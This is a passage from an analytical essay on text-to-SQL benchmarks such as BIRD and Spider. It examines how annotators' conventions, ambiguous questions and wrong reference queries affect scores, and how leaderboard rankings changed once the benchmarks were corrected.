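The figures for ties and counts combine questions from groups of authors who disagree. Spider includes questions from several older datasets written by other researchers. When a question asks for an extreme value, such as the tallest or the oldest, the references by BIRD's and Spider's own authors return a single row in over 90% of open cases. The references from two of the older datasets, Geo (about American geography) and Restaurants, do so in only 21 of 247 cases. Those two datasets make up 8% of the open tie questions but supply 226 of the 397 references that return every tied row.

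The groups also differ on counting. BIRD's references count joined rows in most open questions, while those for the questions imported from the Academic, IMDB and Yelp datasets do so in none of the 39 cases. On the other common choices, every group takes the same interpretation at least 91% of the time.

The wording of the questions doesn't seem to explain the difference in how ties are handled. Suhr, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing*, quote a Geo question asking for the smallest city in Arkansas. It is as singular as "Who is the tallest superhero?", but its reference query finds the minimum population and returns every city with that population. BIRD's query writers would more often sort the cities and take the first. Neither group need have thought about ties, since each way of writing the query handles them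 differently by default.

In reviewing these counts, Xu and colleagues checked only the references with the less common interpretation, so the counts probably overstate how consistent BIRD's and Spider's own writers are. The contrast with Geo and Restaurants still holds, because the review could only have reduced the number of references in those two datasets that return every tied row.

Knowing who wrote a question therefore helps a system match the reference. A system that always predicts one row would match the reference's treatment of ties in 88% of the 3,223 questions. Predicting every tied row for Geo and Restaurants, and one row for the rest, would raise that to 94%.

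### What the conventions do to scores

A mismatch lowers the score only when the two interpretations return different results. The results differed for 156 of the 664 open BIRD questions that Xu and colleagues examined. Those 156 are about a tenth of all BIRD's development questions. Switching to the other interpretation changes the answer to about a quarter of the questions where the choice concerns ties, but only about a tenth of those where it concerns missing values or unmatched rows.

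The one-in-ten figure probably overestimates harmful ambiguity. Xu and colleagues gave the four models 137 questions on which an alternative treatment of ties, counts or joins changes the answer. Two members of the team then checked whether the alternative was a valid reading of each question, and accepted it for only 79. If the same share held for all 156, about 90 questions would remain, or 6% of the development set.

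The models gave 316 answers to the 79 accepted questions. Only 80 (25%) matched the reference answer. Another 99 matched the other valid interpretation, so accepting both would raise accuracy to 57%. The remaining 43% matched neither.

Xu and colleagues selected these 79 questions because changing the reference changes the answer, so a convention can lower a model's score on them. That isn't true of most BIRD questions, so the 79 are not a typical sample. The 99 extra answers come to about 25 per model, so accepting both interpretations would add about 1.6 points to a score on the full development set of 1,534 questions. That estimate is low because it leaves out column choices and differences in format. The losses to ambiguity in ReViSQL's results, which include both, were 4 to 5 points.

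The models disagreed with the reference mostly on ties and counts, the two choices on which the author groups differ. On those questions, 90 answers followed the other interpretation and 37 followed the reference. The remaining answers were to questions about joins, where the models mostly agreed with BIRD's authors: 9 followed the other interpretation and 43 followed the reference.

All four models took the other interpretation on 17 of the 79 questions. These 17 account for 68 of the 99 answers. When four models from two companies agree with each other and not with the reference, the reference may be wrong. One of the 17 asks how many patients with a normal result on a liver test are male. The reference counts 1,924 laboratory records, while the models count 45 patients. Since the question asks for patients, this looks like a reference error, and some of the 32-point gain comes from accepting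 the only correct answer, not a second valid one.

### How a system picks up a convention

A system can learn these conventions from a benchmark's training questions, because each group of authors follows the same conventions in the training and development data.

A model can pick up the question writers' habits through training. In supervised training, it learns to reproduce the text of each reference query, so every reference query that sorts rows and takes the first makes the model more likely to write that form, whether or not the data contain a tie. Reinforcement learning instead rewards queries whose results match the reference's. If two heroes tie and the reference returns only one, a model whose query returns both gets no reward and becomes less likely to write such queries. If there is no tie, both forms get the reward, and the model doesn't learn to prefer either.

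Training on one part of BIRD and testing on another is still normal practice. *COAL-SQL* (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning on 3,000 BIRD training questions and several thousand synthetic ones based on BIRD's databases, then tested it on BIRD's development set.

A system can also learn a convention without training, from examples in its prompt. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) describes a program that searches the training set for questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt, each followed by its reference query. The new question comes last, followed by the word SELECT, and the model continues from there. For a question about the tallest superhero, the search is likely to return other questions about extremes, with queries that show how their writers handled them.

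Very few examples are needed. Suppose a system can't tell whether a question comes from authors who return one tied row 90% of the time or from authors who do so 8.5% of the time, as in Geo and Restaurants. If both are equally likely, its best guess is right about 51% of the time. Now it sees one earlier question by the same authors, whose reference returns one row. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they belong to the first group is

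0.9 / (0.9 + 0.085) = 91%

The chance that the next reference also returns one row is then 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.085, or about 83%.

Some conventions are practically impossible to guess without examples. Suhr and colleagues trained a system on Spider and another large dataset, then tested it on eight older datasets it had not been trained on. In one of them, a request for "papers on semantic parsing" should return the papers' id numbers, not their titles. In another, Restaurants, a "good restaurant" is one with a rating above 2.5. Deng, Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*, add that a request for restaurants in Alameda should return each one's house number and name. Suhr and colleagues attributed 27% of the errors they examined to conventions about which column to return, even though they had tried to remove questions that no system could answer without examples.

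They suggested that a few examples from the same database would help. *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2022) makes the same suggestion after finding acceptable answers on Spider that were marked wrong because of ties or the choice between a name and an ID.

In *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*, Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023) tested what a model learns from such examples. They gave Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, up to 30 other questions and reference queries from the same database. They excluded examples whose SQL had the same structure as the answer, so the model couldn't copy one and change the details. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.6% on Spider and from 26.8% to 71.7% on KaggleDBQA.

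They then varied the examples to see which part mattered. Examples from other databases helped much less. Real questions paired with Codex's own SQL helped a little on Spider and not at all on KaggleDBQA. The annotators' SQL paired with questions Codex made up helped a lot on both. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing how the annotators wrote their queries.

This is consistent with examples teaching conventions, but conventions may not explain the whole gain. The annotators' queries also show which tables belong together and how the database stores its values, which anyone would need to know to write a correct query. Chang and Fosler-Lussier didn't separate the two effects.

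### Is learning the house style a real skill?

Marking models this way has a reasonable defence. A new analyst at a company also has to learn which revenue figure the managers use and whether a customer with two accounts counts once. An answer that uses a different definition may reflect a valid reading of the request, but it doesn't help the person who asked. On this view, a system that learns its users' habits from examples has a valuable skill and should get marks for it.

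dbt Labs' *Building a better data agent benchmark* describes how the company Ramp had its experts in each area write documentation for its analytics agent, then repeatedly updated it and ran tests to confirm that the agent had improved. dbt Labs argues that if business context is the best way to improve an agent, a test on made-up data will always be incomplete. dbt Labs sells software for defining business metrics, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Ramp's example supports it.

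The defence is right about the skill, but BIRD and Spider are poor tests of it. An employer's definitions usually serve a purpose, while many of a benchmark's conventions are by-products of how its annotators write SQL. No hospital would want 1,924 as its number of male patients when it has 45. BIRD's organisers don't seem to have regarded a single tied row as a definition either. As mentioned earlier, their 2023 notice on BIRD-bench accepted queries with or without the tied rows. (Scores marked under that rule would also lose less to ties than Xu and colleagues' figures suggest.)

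A good analyst can also learn a different set of definitions at the next company. A high score on BIRD shows only that a system has learned BIRD's definitions, perhaps from more than 9,000 training questions. If it has learned to return one tied row whatever the setting, it will do worse for users who expect all the tied rows, which is apparently the expected answer in Geo and Restaurants. Chang and Fosler-Lussier's experiment comes closer to testing the ability to learn new definitions, because Codex had to adapt to each database from at most 30 examples.

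Benchmarks built from a company's real questions can still have this problem. Brown (2026), in *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark*, tested 28 models on 201 questions that staff at the database company ClickHouse had put to its internal assistant. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 76.6%. The questions came without verified answers, so Brown had three models from different companies answer each one and accepted a result as correct if at least two reached it. When all three disagreed, Brown dropped the question.

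This procedure removes the dependence on one annotator's query, but it also works against house style, because three outside models are unlikely to guess a definition that only ClickHouse's staff know. They will either disagree, which removes the question, or agree on the more obvious reading, which then becomes the answer key. A model that had learned what the staff meant could lose marks for it. Brown acknowledges that the models may sometimes agree on a wrong answer and hopes to have people check the answers in future.

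## How ambiguity affects rankings as models improve

A benchmark can understate every model's accuracy and still rank the models correctly. Suppose ambiguity and wrong references cost each model the same share c of the answers it gets right. A model with true accuracy a then scores (1 − c)a, and the gap between two models is

(1 − c)a₁ − (1 − c)a₂ = (1 − c)(a₁ − a₂)

Since 1 − c is positive, the better model still scores higher. If c is 10%, models with true accuracies of 80% and 60% score 72% and 54%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

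### Why random label errors preserve the order

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has argued with several colleagues that wrong labels do little harm to rankings. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, analyse a test of yes-or-no questions in which each label is right with probability q, where q is above one half. In the simplest case, the label errors have nothing to do with the models' errors. A model with accuracy a gets the mark if it and the label are both right, or if both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its expected score is therefore

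qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

and the expected gap between two models is (2q − 1)(a₁ − a₂). With 10% of the labels wrong, the gap shrinks to 80% of its true size. With 40% wrong, it shrinks to 20%, but the better model is still ahead on average. In text-to-SQL the gap should shrink less, because a wrong query rarely returns the same result as a wrong reference unless both contain the same mistake.

Benchmark builders usually have several people label each item and take the majority answer. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for ranking two models, spending the same money on one label each for more items is better once the test is large enough. A numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of values found no exception on smaller tests. Taking the majority of three labels per item increases the expected gap between the models by a factor of at most 1.5, while collecting one label each for three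 times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of this research from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking".

Experiments with images point the same way. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people sorted into classes, was the main test of image recognition in the 2010s. Hardt's group built a rough counterpart, ImageNot, by choosing pictures from the web based only on how well their captions matched the class names. ImageNot has the same size and number of classes as ImageNet but little else in common with it. When the researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. In his essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*,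 Hardt concludes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another but accuracy figures do not.

The argument depends on the label errors not favouring the weaker model, as Dorner and Hardt make clear. Only the items on which two models disagree can affect their order. Suppose the better model alone is right on 6% of items and the weaker model alone on 4%, so the true gap is 2 points. If the labels are right for 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, the expected gap is

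(2 × 0.7 − 1) × 6 − (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 4 = 2.4 − 3.2 = −0.8 points

and the weaker model comes out ahead. Dorner and Hardt mention one way this could happen, which is that the weaker model trained on part of the test set. Learning the question writers' conventions could have a similar effect, since the reference then tends to agree with that model when a question is open.

### When the better model ranks lower

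To see how conventions can reverse a ranking, let u be the share of open questions, counting only those where the choice changes the answer. Let a be a model's accuracy on the clear questions, and g the rate at which it agrees with the reference on the open ones. For simplicity, assume the references to the clear questions are all right. The model's expected score is then

(1 − u)a + ug

With a = 1 and the best possible guesses on the open questions, this is the accuracy ceiling.

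Now compare two models, where model 1 is better on clear questions. Its lead in the overall score is

(1 − u)(a₁ − a₂) − u(g₂ − g₁)

so it ranks lower whenever

(1 − u)(a₁ − a₂) < u(g₂ − g₁)

If all models have the same g, the right-hand side is zero and the order never changes, as in the stable cases above. If model 2 agrees with the question writers more often than model 1 does, the order stays the same only if model 1 is far enough ahead on clear questions.

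Suppose 20% of the questions are open, and the two models agree with the references on 45% and 60% of them. Over time, both models get much better at clear questions, but their agreement rates stay the same:

| | Accuracy on clear questions | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, early version | 80% | 73.0% |
| Model 2, early version | 60% | 60.0% |
| Model 1, later version | 98% | 87.4% |
| Model 2, later version | 96% | 88.8% |

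Model 2's better guesses are worth 0.2 × 15 = 3 points throughout. At first, model 1's better SQL is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points, so model 1 leads by 13 points. Later, its better SQL is worth only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, so model 2 leads by 1.4 points. Model 1 still makes half as many mistakes on clear questions (2% compared with 4%).

Dividing the condition by 1 − u gives the lead on clear questions that model 1 needs. Here it is 0.2 × 15 / 0.8 = 3.75 points, and any smaller lead is lost. The required lead depends on how many questions are open and how much the agreement rates differ:

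| Share of open questions | Agreement rates differ by 5 points | by 15 points | by 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 |

BIRD probably has a smaller share of open questions than the 20% in the example. Xu and colleagues' checks put the share at about 6%, not counting ambiguity about column choices and output formats. ReViSQL's loss of 4 to 5 points to ambiguity suggests a share of 8–10%, if it guessed right on half of the open questions. At 10%, a 15-point difference in agreement on the open questions would still reverse the order of two models that score 98% and 96.5% on clear questions.

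A 15-point difference is plausible, because systems vary in how much they have learned of a benchmark's conventions. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 61 of their own requests about ties and counts. Of the answers that matched one of the two interpretations, 76–91% matched the one usual in BIRD and Spider, depending on the model. With so few requests, chance could explain some of that range. But all four were general-purpose models, and the difference may be larger between a general-purpose model and one trained on BIRD's questions.

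The ranking reverses only if the model with better SQL follows the conventions less. That might happen when a strong general model competes with a weaker one trained for the benchmark. But the more capable model could also follow the conventions more, if it is better at inferring what the question writers wanted. If model 1 had the 60% agreement rate and model 2 the 45%, their later scores would be 90.4% and 85.8%. The order would be right, but the 4.6-point lead would be more than twice the real difference on clear questions.

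Hardt points out in his essay that researchers in the ImageNet era typically trained competing models on the same data. Language models instead learn from huge collections of web text, and nobody outside the developers knows how much of it resembles a given test. Hardt compares this to an exam on which a worse student may do better by having prepared more. The stability he found in image rankings is therefore weak evidence about leaderboards where only some systems have trained on the benchmark's training set. He proposes training every model on the same examples of the task before testing. For text-to-SQL, this would let all the models learn the same conventions, which should bring their agreement rates closer together.

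### What the remaining failures consist of

As models improve on clear questions, open questions account for a growing share of their failures. A model fails u(1 − g) of all questions because it guessed differently from the question writers, and (1 − u)(1 − a) because it made a mistake. The share of failures that come from open questions is therefore

u(1 − g) / [u(1 − g) + (1 − u)(1 − a)]

With 20% of the questions open and an agreement rate of 50%, the model always loses 10 points on the open ones, while the number of real mistakes falls:

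| Accuracy on clear questions | Benchmark score | Failures from open questions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 24% |
| 80% | 74% | 38% |
| 90% | 82% | 56% |
| 98% | 88.4% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Someone reading the first model's failures would mostly find bad SQL and might reasonably regard ambiguity as a side issue. In the fourth model's failures on the same benchmark, they would find about six unlucky guesses about what a question meant for each mistake.

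Real failures seem to follow this pattern. Zhu and Choi attributed 69% of ReViSQL's failures to ambiguity when it scored 93–94%. Wrong labels can also account for a large share of errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that earlier models often got wrong. On the images that came from ImageNet, the best of 103 models scored 62.5%, and about half of its errors were on images whose answer key contained no correct answer. The share is high for such a modest score because a collection of images that models often get wrong is also likely to include many mislabelled ones.

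This also changes which improvements raise a developer's score most easily. At 98% accuracy on clear questions, removing every remaining mistake would add only 1.6 points to the score, the same as raising the agreement rate from 50% to 58%. A team may therefore find it easier to improve its ranking by studying how the question writers treat ties than by fixing the last few errors in its SQL, although fixing the errors would help users more.

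### How much of a small lead is luck?

Even without ambiguity, a small lead can be due to the particular questions in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its authors could have written. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a score s on n questions marked right or wrong, it is

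√[s(1 − s) / n]

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question and calculating the standard error of the differences. Some questions are hard for every model, and a sample that contains many of them lowers both scores without affecting the difference much. Many people instead compare the models' separate scores and error margins, which wastes information.

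For right-or-wrong marks, only the questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails contribute to the difference. If model 1 alone is right on a share d₁ of the questions and model 2 alone on a share d₂, the standard error of the difference is

√[(d₁ + d₂ − (d₂ − d₁)²) / n]

The later versions of the two models above score 87.4% and 88.8%. Suppose model 1 is right and model 2 wrong on 2.3% of the questions, and the reverse is true on 3.7%, which gives model 2 its lead of 1.4 points. The table shows the standard errors, in points, for three test sizes, the largest being the size of BIRD's development set.

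| Questions | Error of model 2's score | Error of the lead, from separate scores | Error of the lead, question by question | Chance that model 2 ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 500 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 1,534 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 99% |

(The last column divides ties evenly between the models.)

With 100 questions, a lead of 1.4 points could easily be luck by either method. With 1,534 questions, the separate scores give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 3.7 points, so model 2's lead could still be luck. The question-by-question comparison narrows the interval to about 0.2 to 2.6 points, so the lead is statistically significant.

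Model 2 scores higher even though it is weaker on clear questions. The statistics are correct, because model 2 would also score higher on more questions of this kind, but they don't show that it writes better SQL. It leads because it agrees with the question writers more often on ambiguous questions. A larger sample of such questions makes this misleading order more likely, raising its chance from 71% with 100 questions to 99% with 1,534.

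Dorner and Hardt's advice to collect more items instead of better labels therefore works for random errors but not for conventions. Adding thousands of questions by the same writers would shrink the standard error towards zero, but the 1.4 points would remain. Questions by other writers would help more if those writers settle open choices differently, because a model whose habits match one group's choices would then lose marks on the other group's questions.

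Running each model several times doesn't remove the bias either, because a model that reliably returns every tied hero will lose the mark on every run. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers, and repeated runs reduce only the second. In one of his examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

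#### Questions that share a database

The standard errors above assume that each question is an independent draw. But BIRD's 1,534 development questions come from only 11 databases, and a model that misunderstands one database may fail many of the questions about it. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

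The effect can be large even if questions on the same database are only slightly related. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model in which any two questions in a group have the same correlation, ρ. With m questions in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

BIRD has about 139 development questions per database. If ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be about 1.5, which would raise the standard error of model 2's lead from 0.6 to about 1.0 points, and the lead would no longer be significant. This adjustment matters when the score is meant to predict how models will do on new databases, as it usually is. Published error margins often leave out such complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing which found that standard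 errors in typical language model evaluations are 40–60% too small.

### How often are the top models too close to separate?

Leading models often differ only slightly in score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated if its scores can't reliably separate the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the scores can't separate the top models but are still far from that limit, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might score clearly higher than the rest.

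Their measure starts with the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

exp(−R²)

which is 1 when the top five models are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The index was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. For 14 of those it was at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who replaced the number of questions in the standard error with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. A test with 1,534 questions then counts as if it had 39. Near a score of 90%, its standard error becomes 4.8 points instead of 0.8, and the index is high whenever the top five models are within about 4 points of each other. With the ordinary formula, they would have to be within about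 0.65 points.

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this matters by repeating the calculation with the full number of questions. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ordinary formula gives smaller standard errors, so it would put fewer benchmarks in the high-saturation categories. The study is good evidence that top scores on many benchmarks are within a few points of each other, close enough for conventions to decide the order. It is weaker evidence that the differences are too small to measure, especially because its formula doesn't compare models question by question.

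Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Hiding the test questions made no clear difference, though only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private tests. The lack of a clear difference would not be surprising if conventions were part of the cause of saturation, since models can learn them from the public training questions.

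Akhtar and colleagues can't determine how much of the bunching comes from ambiguity. They use the best observed score as a stand-in for the limit, so they can't distinguish a benchmark on which every model has mastered the clear questions from one on which all the models have stopped improving for another reason. They recorded whether each benchmark had documented problems, a category that includes ambiguity, wrong answers and leaked test questions. The 40 benchmarks with such problems were more often saturated than the other 20, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, and people have had more time to find problems in them.

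## Rankings before and after benchmarks were corrected

Correcting faulty questions and scoring the same systems again can show whether the faults distorted the ranking. Two research teams have done this with questions from BIRD. The rankings changed considerably in both studies, but wrong reference queries seem to explain more of the change than ambiguous questions do.

### A first test on banking questions

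Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, checked all 106 of BIRD's development questions about a bank's clients, accounts and loans. Two SQL experts on the team independently looked for faults. They found faults in 52 of the questions (49%), and the reference query was wrong for 22.

The experts found faulty wording in 44 questions, though often the fault wasn't ambiguity. They recorded 23 spelling or grammar errors, 17 vague or ambiguous questions and 10 other problems, such as capital letters that don't match the database. One of the ambiguous questions asks for a list of withdrawals without specifying which columns to return.

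The team then tested four systems. Two simply gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the question, its hint and a description of the tables. The other two, DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, divide the task into steps with a separate prompt for each. Both ran on GPT-3.5 because the team couldn't afford to run them on GPT-4.

| Version of the questions | Order of the systems |
|---|---|
| original | MAC-SQL slightly ahead of the other three |
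| references corrected | both plain models ahead of DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, which tie for last |
| references and questions corrected | plain GPT-4 first, then the other three close together, with DIN-SQL slightly ahead |

MAC-SQL's score fell when the references were corrected, presumably because it had been credited for answers that repeated some of the annotators' mistakes. Clearer wording can't explain this first change in the rankings, because the questions had not yet changed. It may explain part of the second change, but only 17 of the 50 wording faults were vague or ambiguous questions, and better grammar may have helped the systems just as much.

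The results come from a single run. With 106 questions, each question is worth almost one percentage point and the standard error of a score can be nearly 5 points, so MAC-SQL's slight lead on the original questions could easily have been due to chance. The models are also long out of date. Still, the study was an early sign that errors in BIRD could make elaborate systems look better than they were compared with simple ones.

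### Sixteen systems on a corrected sample

Jin and Zhu carried out a larger version of this experiment. They first audited two benchmarks using an AI reviewer, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that ran test queries on each database and flagged suspected faults. SQL experts checked the reports and then looked for similar faults in other questions. They found faults in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD's Mini-Dev set and in 76 of the 121 questions with public references (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 for the Snowflake database system.

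To measure the effect on rankings, they drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query for 41 questions, the wording for 19, the hint for 17 and the database for 6. They then ran all 16 open-source systems from BIRD's leaderboard that they could reproduce. They also scored the systems on a version in which people had corrected only the references. These are the results for seven of the systems, with ranks in brackets:

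| System | Original | Only references corrected | Everything corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1st) | 69% (13th) | 71% (7th) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2nd) | 71% (7th) | 69% (11th) |
| GSR | 66% (4th) | 75% (3rd) | 68% (13th) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6th) | 75% (3rd) | 81% (1st) |
| CHESS | 62% (7th) | 80% (1st) | 81% (1st) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14th) | 70% (10th) | 75% (5th) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15th) | 58% (15th) | 52% (16th) |
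| Average of all 16 | 62.4% | 70.4% | 70.5% |

CHESS, which has GPT-4o write several candidate queries and then tests them, rose from 7th place to joint 1st once everything was corrected. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 2nd to 11th. GSR fell nine places despite gaining 2 points, because most of the others gained more. Kang, who co-wrote the study, says in the talk *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken* that the 16 systems' scores moved by an average of 9.6 points, up or down. The average change in rank was five places.

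Jin and Zhu summarise the changes with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The ranking on the 100 original questions correlated at 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the sample represents the benchmark fairly well. The rankings on the original and fully corrected samples correlated at only 0.32.

### Two faults in one question

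Ambiguity and reference errors can be hard to separate, as in the question about the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. Its reference query wrongly sorts lap times as text. The question also doesn't specify whether to return a name or an ID, or whether it covers one year's race or every race called the French Grand Prix.

On the original data, the sorting error did no harm, because the text sort happened to find the right driver. The open choices could do harm, since a system that returned the driver's name would lose the mark. Jin and Zhu's corrections settled both choices, fixed the sort and added the 11-minute lap. Now consider how two systems would do on the question:

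| What the system does | Original mark | Corrected mark |
|---|---|---|
| sorts times as text and returns the ID | right | wrong |
| sorts times correctly and returns a name unless asked for the ID | wrong | right |

The first system loses its mark because the new data expose its sorting mistake, and the second gains one because the question now specifies the ID. Their order reverses for two separate reasons, which readers can't tell apart by comparing total scores.

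### How many of the faults are ambiguity?

Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of the 263 faulty questions in BIRD and 18 of the 76 in Spider 2.0. The most common fault in both benchmarks was a reference query based on a misunderstanding of the data or the tables.

Zhou and colleagues found a much smaller share of ambiguous questions, 14 of 166 faulty ones, but this is too low for BIRD as a whole because of how they chose the questions. Only 68 of the 166 came from a random sample of 200. The other 98 came from a search for questions where BIRD's organisers had later changed the reference query but not the wording or the hint, and such questions are unlikely to be ambiguous. Ambiguous questions could make up at most 21% of the faulty questions in the random sample, if all 14 came from it.

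| Questions checked | Faulty | Ambiguous, out of the faulty questions | Ambiguous, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 106 from BIRD on banking (Wretblad and colleagues) | 49% | 17 of 52 (33%) | 16% |
| 498 from BIRD Mini-Dev (Jin and Zhu) | 53% | 78 of 263 (30%) | 16% |
| 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow (Jin and Zhu) | 63% | 18 of 76 (24%) | 15% |
| 200 from BIRD at random (Zhou and colleagues) | 34% | at most 14 of 68 (21%) | at most 7% |

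Much of the disagreement about how faulty BIRD is may be about ambiguity. Without the 78 ambiguous questions, Jin and Zhu's rate for BIRD would fall from 53% to 37%, close to the 34% in Zhou and colleagues' random sample.

Zhou and colleagues also built a program, SALUS, to estimate the error rate without checking every question by hand. Four language models each write a query for a question, and the program compares the queries' results and structure with those of the reference. It learns how reliable each model is for each kind of query. After adjusting for the program's own mistakes, they estimated an error rate of 37% for BIRD, the figure mentioned earlier, and 27% for Spider's development set. The BIRD figure is for a November 2025 release that the organisers had already revised, but the revision had left 47 of the 68 faulty questions in the random sample unchanged.

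The shares in the table also depend on what each team calls an error. A team that treated whether to count repeats as an open choice, as Xu and colleagues do, would classify some of the reference errors as ambiguity instead.

### What correcting only the references changes

Jin and Zhu found that correcting only the references, without making the questions clearer, raised the average score by 8 points. Correcting the wording, hints and databases as well added only 0.1 points, partly because some wrong queries that used to pass failed once rows were added to the databases. Without those rows, the average would have been 71.8%, which is 1.4 points higher than with only the references corrected.

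CHESS gained 19 points, 18 of them from the corrected references, and those 18 were enough to put it in first place. CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where Jin and Zhu changed only the reference. Its original query already matched the corrected reference on 11 of them. Five of the 12 original references had counted the same thing more than once.

CHESS led SFT CodeS-15B, a model fine-tuned for text-to-SQL, by 6 points on the original sample and by 29 after the full correction. Nine questions account for 18 of the 23 extra points. On all nine, SFT CodeS-15B was marked right and CHESS wrong before the correction, and the results were reversed afterwards. The correction changed only the reference for three of these questions. It also changed the question or hint for the other six, so ambiguity may have played a part.

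All four systems whose scores fell after the full correction depend on text-to-SQL examples. OpenSearch-SQL puts similar training questions in its prompt, and Contextual-SQL selects from many candidate queries with a model trained on BIRD's training set. The other two, DTS-SQL and SFT CodeS-15B, use fine-tuned models. These systems may have learned the annotators' mistakes along with their conventions. Kang reports that a small model trained on 164 uncorrected BIRD questions learned to count repeats and did about 5% worse than one trained on corrected versions. But CSC-SQL and OmniSQL also use fine-tuned models, and they gained 7 and 9 points.

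Correcting the wording and hints changed the average little but did change the order. GSR fell from 3rd to 13th, while Contextual-SQL recovered from 13th to 7th. The rank correlation between the rankings before and after this stage was 0.59, compared with about 0.39 between the original ranking and the one with only the references corrected. Both stages therefore changed the order considerably, but ambiguity could matter only in the second, which corrected the wording and hints.

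### How reliable are the new rankings?

With 100 questions, small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. Eight of the 16 systems originally scored between 58% and 62%, so 4 more correct answers could move a system from 14th place to 7th. The rank correlations are also uncertain because they are based on only 16 systems. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.32 is roughly −0.2 to 0.7.

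Chance differences between runs may have contributed too. CHESS gained 26 marks and lost 4 on the corrected questions, a net gain of 22, but its total rose by only 19, so it must have lost a net 3 marks on the uncorrected questions. This was probably because CHESS wrote different queries the second time, or because changes to the shared databases and their descriptions affected other questions. Jin and Zhu give only one score per system for each version, so readers can't tell how much the scores would vary from run to run.

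The new scores also depend on how the correctors interpreted the questions. Jin and Zhu scored the systems on the original questions against two sets of corrected references. People wrote one set by following each question as written, while the AI reviewer wrote the other as if the question's wording would also be corrected. The systems averaged 70.4% on the first set and 64.6% on the second, a difference of almost 6 points. The order of the systems changed less, with a correlation of about 0.90 between the two rankings.

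The ten systems that use GPT-4o gained 11 points on average after the corrections, compared with 3 for the other six. The corrections could favour systems built on OpenAI's models, because Jin and Zhu revised each question until they and the reviewer based on OpenAI's o3 agreed. However, five of the other six systems use models trained for text-to-SQL. The sixth, Alpha-SQL, uses an off-the-shelf model from the Chinese company Alibaba and gained 13 points. This suggests that training on faulty examples affected the gains more than which company made the model, although one system is weak evidence.

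Rewriting a question can introduce new faults. Spider 2.0's organisers rewrote 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025 to make them less ambiguous. Jin and Zhu found that this reduced the share of faulty questions only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new faults in six questions. One of the six asks for the percentage of motorcyclist deaths in certain collisions, but the organisers added a formula that divides deaths by collisions, so the result could exceed 100%.

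A later experiment gives some support to the new order. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Iteration Without Elaboration*, tested six systems on all 498 corrected Mini-Dev questions, four of which were also in Jin and Zhu's study:

| System | Jin and Zhu, 100 corrected questions | Lu and colleagues, 498 corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 81% | 85.3% |
| RSL-SQL | 76% | 84.1% |
| MAC-SQL | 75% | 66.1% |
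| DIN-SQL | 70% | 70.3% |

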